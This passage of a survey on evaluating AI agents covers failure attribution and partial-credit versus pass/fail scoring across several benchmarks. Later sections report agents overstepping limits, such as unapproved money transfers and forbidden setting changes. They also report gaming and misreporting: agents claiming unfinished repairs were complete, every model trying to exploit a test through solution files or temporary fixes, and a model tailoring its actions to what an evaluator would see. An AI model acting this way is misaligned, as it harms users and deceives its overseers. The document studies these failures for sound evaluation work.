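Guo and colleagues drew their 450 test cases equally from three workflows. Human experts marked 150 of the runs step by step and rated 195 of the 987 steps as failing. The table shows how many of those 195 steps each method found, and how often it identified the root cause the experts had chosen.

| Method | Failing steps found | Root cause accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the final output | 41% | – |
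| Hand-written rules | 58% | 45% |
| Judge scores each step without the graph | 67% | 38% |
| Judge scores each step with the graph | 89% | 72% |

The 41% was bound to be low because that judge scores only the last step, so it can detect an earlier failure only if the failure visibly damages the final output. The 67% is a fairer comparison for the 89%, because both step-level methods use the same judge and the same marking instructions. The program assigns the inherited and root-cause labels only after the judge has scored a step, so the labels can't explain the rise from 67% to 89%. The score probably rises because the judge detects more failures when it is given each step's inputs.

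The method's 72% accuracy is good given that pairs of experts agreed on the root cause 81% of the time. When the method was wrong, its answer was one link away from the right one 72% of the time. A more aggressive version searched all the earlier steps and chose the lowest-scoring one as the root cause. This raised accuracy to 75% but also raised the rate of false accusations from 6% to 14%. Engineers who tried the tool said that being sent to a distant step that wasn't at fault wasted more time than the extra accuracy saved.

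Across all 450 cases, the method counted 535 of 847 step failures as inherited, which is the 63% given earlier. The workflows averaged between 3.8 and 6.1 steps per run, so 847 failures would be about 37% of all steps. In the sample they marked, however, the experts failed only 20% of steps, and the judge was no harsher than they were. The 63% may therefore come from a different mix of runs than the accuracy figures do.

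To check the named causes, Guo and colleagues took 30 failing runs, replaced the output of the supposed root cause with a correct one, and scored the later steps again. This resembles a corrected-input run in which the tester corrects only one step. The later scores improved in 26 of the 30 runs, by an average of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the named step mattered, but weaker evidence that the errors began there, because correcting any wrong value along the way should help the steps after it. Guo and colleagues also point out that some of the gain may come from the judge scoring a step more leniently when its input looks better.

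The agents were 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, doing short tasks in a mostly fixed order. On runs from two outside benchmarks, root-cause accuracy fell to 61% for simulated retail support, 55% for simulated airline support, and 52% for software repair.

A developer may not need the method to find the right cause in every run, though. In a four-month pilot, it traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off the company policies the agent had retrieved. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points. A cause that common will stand out even if the method gets a quarter of runs wrong. But a partial score for a single run depends on the diagnosis of that run, so a wrong diagnosis can make the score wrong too.

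### Longer runs and harder benchmarks

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in the first tests, the best methods identified the exact step of this error in only 25.5% of runs in one of the benchmark's two sets and 8.8% in the other.

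In the first set, an algorithm assembled the teams, and no run has more than ten steps. In the second, people designed the teams, and the runs average 52 steps; the longest has 130.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. Its method first has a model write down what a sound solution would require, without reading the middle of the run, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning can't mislead it. The model then picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. The labels can show that a step only builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error, or corrects the earlier error. They let the method blame a second mistake that comes after the first, which the rule in *AgentEval* often can't do. Finally, the model takes up to three candidates, predicts whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer, and chooses the earliest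 that qualifies. This last test relies entirely on the model's prediction, because the agent never reruns any steps.

The two figures come from different versions of the method. The version that reached 46.0% on the short runs got 25.9% on the long ones. Even when answers within five steps of the correct one were accepted, the best version was right on only 53.4% of the long runs.

One reason a scorer can miss the original mistake is that it may not look very bad. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, then spent many steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look much worse than the click. The paper's method scores how suspicious each step is, using the internal activity of a small open model as it reads the run. It then passes part of each later step's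 score back to the earlier steps that step drew on, which it estimates from the model's attention. Passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones.

Two other methods from October 2026 did about as well or better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to recognize decisive errors from a model's internal activity. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model draw a dependency graph and then trace the sources and effects of each suspicious step. In one *DeFA* example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and reported five films instead of six at step 19. Following the links from step 19 to 16 to 12 and checking the table shows that the agent misread correct information,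 so the method identifies step 16 as the decisive error.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact step. Where a source reports the two sets separately, the last column gives their average, weighted by number of runs.

| Source | Short runs | Long runs | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues, best single version | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 42% |
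| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7% |

The rows differ in more than method. The sources used different models, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs because they needed the rest for setup.

Blaming the wrong step affects some scores more than others. If the agent made one mistake in a 50-step run, the share of steps without their own mistakes is 49/50 whichever step the scorer blames. But $(k-1)/n$, the share of steps before the first error, changes by 0.1 if the scorer is off by five steps. On the long runs, the scorer would often be off by at least that much.

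### Why the figures differ so much

The runs behind the 72% and 29.1% differed in length and structure, so the figures don't show that the older method is better. The runs in *AgentEval* had about five steps, so a random guess would be right about a fifth of the time. On the long runs of Who&When, Jin and colleagues found that random guessing was right 6% of the time. The workflows in *AgentEval* also followed a fairly regular order, and its program could reconstruct most of the links from the log, but a conversation among several agents often doesn't show who relied on what.

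The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of method. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting an error, so the cause is known. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues' method located the exact step 80.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% on the original benchmark using the same model. Showing that model the whole run and asking for the mistake worked 69.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% on the original. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally.

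Results from different papers can differ widely even on the same benchmark. Jin and colleagues also showed models the whole run, using different models and a larger sample of runs, and got between 21% and 33% on *Who&When Pro*. Their own method reached 91.4%, but only after training on other runs from that benchmark.

A more basic problem is that some failed runs contain no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failed customer-service runs in which success meant leaving a database in the right state. They replayed each run, looking for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 runs, or 11%, contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

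When a run had no decisive error, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their test sets. They propose reporting how far a method beats the best fixed-position rule. Such rules do poorly on Who&When, where always naming the first step is right in only 16% of short runs and always naming the last step is right in 12% of long ones, so the newer methods' results there clearly reflect some learning.

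Other runs have too many errors for a single label. In TRAIL, another collection of marked runs, annotators found more than one error in 81% of 143 runs, averaging about four per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps per run and has the model give a reason and a better action for each. This suits partial credit better than identifying one mistake, because a fair score has to count all the agent's own mistakes.

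### Rerunning the agent from a suspected step

Most of these methods ask a model what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead restores the exact state before a step, has the same model choose that step again, and continues the run to the end. An agent doesn't always make the same choice, so the method repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails.

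Suppose the agent in the sales report picks the wrong metric in turn 2 in 30% of runs, including the original one, and does everything else correctly. Reruns from turn 3 always fail, because the profit figures have already been fetched. Reruns from turn 2 fail only 30% of the time, because the agent chooses the metric again. But so do reruns from turn 1, where the agent asked a sensible question about the region, because they also repeat turn 2. The tester therefore can't tell from the size of the drop in failure rate whether the mistake was in turn 1 or turn 2.

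Shah's solution is to blame the latest step at which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference, which is turn 2 in this example. However, if the agent sometimes repairs its mistakes, this rule can move the blame from the turn where it made the mistake to the turn where it last had a chance to notice. Suppose that in turn 3 the agent has a 10% chance of noticing the word "profit" and fetching the right table. Rerunning from turn 3 would then fix one run in ten, and with enough reruns that difference would become clear, so the rule would blame turn 3. These are different faults, and a developer might want to know about both.

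Shah also handles failures that need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses it afresh. Holding both mistakes in place gives a failure rate of 1, holding one gives 0.3, and holding neither gives 0.09. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors, averages what each mistake adds with and without the other:

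$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

Each step therefore gets half of the total effect of 0.91. In a simulated run with this structure, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. A scorer could use such shares to split a deduction between two mistakes instead of assigning it all to one.

The main drawback is cost. If the tester reruns an $n$-step run $K$ times from every step, the agent has to take

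$$K \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

new steps, assuming that the reruns are as long as the original. With 20 reruns per step, a 5-step run needs 300 steps, the equivalent of 60 full runs. A 50-step run needs 25,500, the equivalent of 510. Shapley values can cost far more, because the number of combinations doubles with every step. Shah's software samples some of them and stops when it reaches a budget.

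Rerunning also requires tools that the tester can safely use again. An agent that sends a refund or an email can't take it back, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. The accuracy tests use small artificial models with a known cause. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds mistakes in real agents' runs.

### When the scorer makes the early mistake

A method that traces errors through a graph can also spread its own errors through that graph. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a checker for models' written reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences, works out which earlier sentences each one relies on, checks factual claims on the web and tests the logic with a program. If it judges a sentence wrong, it also flags later sentences that depend on it.

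The checker was tested on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80% of the wrong sentences in a piece, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, GPT-5 found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. Of the checker's false alarms, 44.48% were inherited from an earlier verdict.

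In one case, the reasoning correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 21 − 6, and both 21 and 6 are triangular. But the checker found a similar, non-equivalent claim on the web, mistook it for a refutation, and flagged 18 consecutive steps. Another burst of flags in the same piece covered 98 steps. If a scorer had deducted marks for each flag, most of the deductions would have come from the checker's mistakes.

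In *AgentEval*, a false alarm can have the opposite effect and make a root cause look inherited. If the judge wrongly fails a sound step, a real mistake in the next step is labeled "inherited", and a scorer who forgives inherited errors would excuse it. Guo and colleagues report that the judge wrongly failed 7% of sound steps. If these errors are independent, a root cause in a step that depends on one sound step has a 7% chance of being mislabeled, rising to 14% if the step depends on two.

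False alarms that spread from one sentence to others are easier to check than scattered ones. Chen and colleagues display the links between flagged sentences so that a reader can trace a group of related flags back to its source. For the 18 flags about triangular numbers, the reader would have had to check only one sentence.

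## When should a nearly finished task still count as a failure?

A nearly finished task should still count as a failure if someone will rely on the result without checking it, or if the missing part makes the rest useless or harmful. Suppose an agent finds the right invoice, calculates the right amount and gets approval, but then pays the wrong account. The supplier still hasn't been paid, even though every earlier step was correct. Partial credit is still useful for finding faults and for comparing systems that almost never finish, so the choice of score depends on what the tester wants to know.

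### Grading only the records an agent leaves behind

Microsoft's ThinkingBox gives no credit for unfinished work. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the customer learns of the failure only at check-in.

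ThinkingBox therefore checks the database. The quiet-room task passes only if the booking contains the request, the support ticket shows the correct resolution, and the agent has told the customer that the room is subject to availability. The agent can take any route, but the database comparison also detects changes it shouldn't have made, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's record. *Agent-Diff* (2026) similarly compares snapshots of the agent's environment from before and after the run.

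In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had every model attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar pass rates, at 66.5% and 65.4%, but Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and GPT-5.4 only 25.2%. Opus 5 passed the remaining tasks 36% of the time on average. If its chance of passing had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed almost none of them on all 20 attempts. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

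A developer can't learn what went wrong from a score of zero, and can learn little more from a score of 0.8. Li and colleagues diagnosed failures by sorting the failed runs by what happened in their logs. Averaged across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, failed lookup or similar problem that the agent never recovered from. In another 10.3%, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong. Diagnosis is a good reason to keep the trajectory and the result of each check, which a tester can do whatever the headline score.

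A strict score can also miss failures that its checks don't cover. In 477 of the 507 tasks, ThinkingBox doesn't test what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change and then misreports it still passes.

### Correct totals and wrong payments

An agent can do most of a task correctly and still produce a result worth very little. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one task, the agent has to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners, taking account of other assets they have received. Gemini 4 Argon (in all eight attempts) and Grok 4.7 (in seven) valued the assets correctly but didn't account for an unpaid $275 debt owed to one partner. She received $165 too much and the other two received too little, which a check on the total would have missed because the payments still added up to exactly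 $40,000.

Agents also moved money without permission. In one run, Gemini saw that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. Rupawalla checked nine tasks for this and found that 41 of the 255 attempts that carried out the action broke the approval rules.

*Bank-World* gives 0 to any attempt that fails a mandatory requirement, so all 41 attempts with approval failures scored 0. Of the 1,600 attempts, 658 got full marks, 812 got 0 and only 130 got something in between. Those 130 averaged about 0.93, so partial credit in this test usually means that the agent got everything essential right and missed something minor.

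An ordinary pass/fail score hides this distinction. In a task on equipment financing, all four models usually overwrote a note and lost part of the record of an earlier review. Gemini got full marks in one of eight attempts and averaged 0.94. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in none of its eight attempts and averaged 0.12. In five of them, it also overpaid suppliers by a total of $21,320. The pass rates make the two models look almost equally bad, but a bank would much rather lose part of a note than $21,320.

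The gate can also seem harsh. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to pay off a truck loan, and it paid the correct $33,953.34 in all eight attempts. In five of them, however, it had approval to pay $33,973.81 and didn't ask for new approval for the lower amount. Those five attempts scored 0, including two in which it also divided the remaining money correctly. A bank may reasonably insist on exact approvals, and in that case the zero is a fair measure of whether the agent can work unsupervised, though it understates the agent's ability to settle a loan.

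### Repairs that cause new damage

Stopping halfway can leave things worse than before. In one *ClawForge* task, an agent has to remove an outdated item from a team's task list and add the correct one. Only adding the new item leaves the team with two conflicting instructions, and only removing the old one leaves it with none. No model passed more than 17.4% of tasks of this type.

Computer operations offer more serious cases. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, planted faults in a system run by Kubernetes, software that manages applications across a group of computers. They argue that an agent should get some credit if it detects, diagnoses and partly fixes a fault before time runs out, but not full marks if its fix causes new damage. Their score gives 0.20 for detecting the fault, 0.30 for diagnosing it, 0.30 for fixing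 it and 0.20 for causing no new damage.

Both arguments are sensible, but the weights have an odd consequence.

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Detects and diagnoses the fault, then stops | 0.70 |
| Detects, diagnoses and fixes the fault, but breaks something else | 0.80 |
| Detects, diagnoses and fixes the fault without new damage | 1.00 |

An agent that breaks something else outscores one that diagnoses the problem correctly and leaves the repair to an engineer. If the new damage were lost customer data, most engineers would prefer the second agent. Odmark and colleagues do limit the danger with a program that saves the system's state before certain changes and reverses them if the service gets worse. They don't report how often agents' fixes caused damage.

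*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 20 repair tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs. To pass, an agent had to restore the service while users' requests kept arriving, make a repair that lasted, leave the protected data intact, and change only what the task allowed. In 448 (23%) of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed a setting it wasn't allowed to alter. Some of those changes may have been harmless, so 23% isn't exactly a rate of damage.

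In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs (41%) still failed. In about half of the 672, the only problem was that the service hadn't properly recovered, often because the agent stopped too soon or left damage from the original fault. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. In 38 runs, for example, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far. A checklist of the reference actions would have given all 672 runs full marks.

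### Can a person finish the job?

The best argument against pass/fail scoring is that people often work alongside agents. If an agent drafts nine sections of a ten-section document, a person can write the last one. Pass/fail scoring gives that draft no credit, even though it may have saved the person hours.

For partial credit to measure this benefit, higher scores should mean less work for the person who takes over. None of the studies discussed so far has tested this by timing people as they finish agents' failed runs. The relationship may not be simple, because a missing section is obvious and takes a predictable time to write, whereas a wrong figure on page two may take longer to find than to correct. Comet's slide deck, which Gill and colleagues considered practically unusable, still met more than half of its checks.

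The person also has to know that the work is unfinished. *Incident-Arena* includes 12 tasks with more than one fault. For each run, Fu and colleagues compared how much of the reference repair it carried out with whether it passed.

| Share of the reference repair carried out | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 964 | 53% |
| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

In 549 of the 595 partial repairs (92%), the agent said the job was complete. An engineer who believed it would have had no reason to look for the remaining faults. Testers who want to reward work that people can finish could therefore give partial credit only when the agent accurately reports what is left to do.

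The table is also the closest available evidence on whether partial progress predicts full success. Partial repairs passed slightly more often than no repair, but both rarely passed. These figures compare progress and success within the same run, so they don't show whether an agent that gets halfway today will succeed after further development. The AI Security Institute's step counts rose before the first full solve of its 32-step range, but they predicted its timing poorly.

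A correct diagnosis may be a weak predictor of a valid repair. Fu and colleagues cite *R2Act* (2026), in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) measures each stage of incident handling separately, rather than diagnosis alone, and records any attempt at a forbidden operation.

### Marks for doing nothing, and systems tuned to collect marks

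As with the PowerPoint tasks, an agent can sometimes pass checks without acting. In a *ClawForge* task about preparing a software release in Berlin, the main checks are that:

- the existing item is still on the task list;
- the agent has created or updated a handover file;
- there is no duplicate item;
- the missing meeting is on the calendar.

An idle agent passes the first and third, so it would score 0.5 if the four had equal weight. Idle agents can also score above 0 in *Bank-World*. Its gate prevents this in 45 of the 50 tasks, but in the other five an idle agent would score between 0.67 and 0.90 if the judge passed every remaining requirement. Rupawalla didn't have a judge mark those idle runs, so their actual scores could be much lower.

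A tester can correct for this by scoring an idle agent first. If the idle agent scores $s_0$ and the real one scores $s$, the share of the available improvement that the real agent achieved is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

With $s_0 = 0.5$, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.30. A negative result, which means the agent did worse than if it had left everything alone, would also reveal some of the harmful repairs described above.

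A harder problem is that developers may tune their systems to raise the score. If most of the marks are for visible progress, an agent could score higher by opening the right files and writing a plausible plan while skipping the one step that matters. Models sometimes act on guesses about how testers will mark them. While Rupawalla was developing *Bank-World*, Gemini considered paying a customer a single credit of $204 but reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". It then paid $121 and $83 separately, which was harmless because the customer still got the right amount.

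Strict scoring doesn't stop models from trying to exploit a test. *Incident-Arena* is pass/fail, and Fu and colleagues still found that every model tried to exploit it, such as by looking for solution files or using a temporary fix to get past the checks. A judge model identified these attempts, but it sometimes disagreed with other judges, so their exact frequency is uncertain. To find out whether partial credit makes the problem worse, researchers would have to tune the same system on each kind of score and compare the results, which none of the studies discussed here does.

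### Do the two scores rank systems alike?

*ClawForge* reports both scores for seven models on 362 tasks, and the two rankings are very different. The last column below shows the estimated average partial score on failed tasks, assuming every passed task scores 1.

| Model | Tasks passed | Partial score | Estimated partial score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 0.787 | 0.61 |
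| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 0.747 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 0.808 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 39.5% | 0.807 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 0.788 | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 0.740 | 0.60 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.11, which is close to zero. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, because each pass rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points and several models are closer together than that. But some differences within particular types of task are larger. On tasks that involved repairing outdated records, o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex both had a partial score of 0.68, but o3 passed 33.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex only 13.0%.

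*ClawForge* attributes many failures to near misses, in which the agent completed most of the task but left out one final action, as opposed to early breakdowns. Its step counts help to separate different kinds of failure. On tasks whose reference solution had seven steps, GPT-5.3-Codex took 8.2 steps on average and passed 28.9%, while Opus 4.6 took 19.9 and passed 37.8%. Codex tended to work efficiently and miss something, while Opus explored for longer and finished more often. (The step counts for the Claude models come from incomplete sets of runs, so the comparison is approximate.)

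The scores on failed tasks are weaker evidence of near misses than they seem, because they include the credit an agent would get for doing nothing. If doing nothing scores 0.5, a failed run that scores 0.6 has achieved only a fifth of what was left to do. An average of 0.6 can also come from a mixture of nearly finished runs and very poor ones.

The two scores agree more closely in *Bank-World*. In its single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment and no further messages. In the multi-turn tasks, a simulated manager provides information, approves requests and changes instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first set of multi-turn scores below, and Opus 5.5 then judged the same runs.

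| Model | Single-turn score | Single-turn full passes | Multi-turn score, Sol as judge | Multi-turn score, Opus as judge | Multi-turn full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 0.566 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 0.571 | 36.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% |

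With Sol as judge, the same model leads on both scores in each setting, but the order of the models below it changes. Gemini is ahead of Opus on the single-turn partial score but behind it on full passes, because Gemini had 28 attempts with partial credit and Opus had four. The gate probably explains much of the agreement between the two rankings. Only 8% of attempts received partial credit, so the average score depends mostly on the number of full passes.

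When Opus replaced Sol as the judge, Gemini took the lead on the multi-turn partial score by 0.005. Opus still had the most full passes, and the two judges agreed on whether an attempt fully passed 98.6% of the time. A gated partial score can be more sensitive to the judge than a pass rate is, because a changed verdict on one mandatory requirement can move an attempt from 0 to 0.9 without making it a full pass. But neither lead means much, since Rupawalla found all the differences between models in the multi-turn setting inconclusive.

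Partial credit is most valuable when systems almost never pass, but even then it takes enough runs to get a reliable estimate. Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent did better when it could read reports on similar past incidents. For one type of fault, the reports raised the score by an estimated 0.17 with three runs per condition. The estimate fell to 0.09 with 20 runs and to −0.03 with 40.

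### Which score to use

The repeated attempts in ThinkingBox suggest that evaluators should summarize the same runs in nearly opposite ways for release decisions and for danger assessments. A company that relies on an agent needs to know how often it fails, while someone assessing a dangerous ability needs to know whether the agent can ever succeed, because an attacker can keep trying.

| Use | Score | Reason |
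|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release an agent | Pass/fail over repeated attempts, with harmful failures counted separately | Users depend on the finished result, and a harmless omission is less serious than an unauthorized payment. |
| Debugging | The result of every check, plus the likely root cause | A developer needs to know what failed and where. A single number, strict or partial, doesn't show this. |
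| Comparing weak systems | Partial credit above what an idle agent earns, next to the pass rate | Pass rates near zero can't separate the systems, but easy marks can make them look better than they are. |
| Tracking dangerous capabilities | Milestones reached on average and in the best run, plus whether any attempt succeeds | A zero can be falsely reassuring when a model is getting closer or when a skilled person could finish the attack. A low milestone count isn't proof of safety either, since one difficult early step can hide other abilities. |
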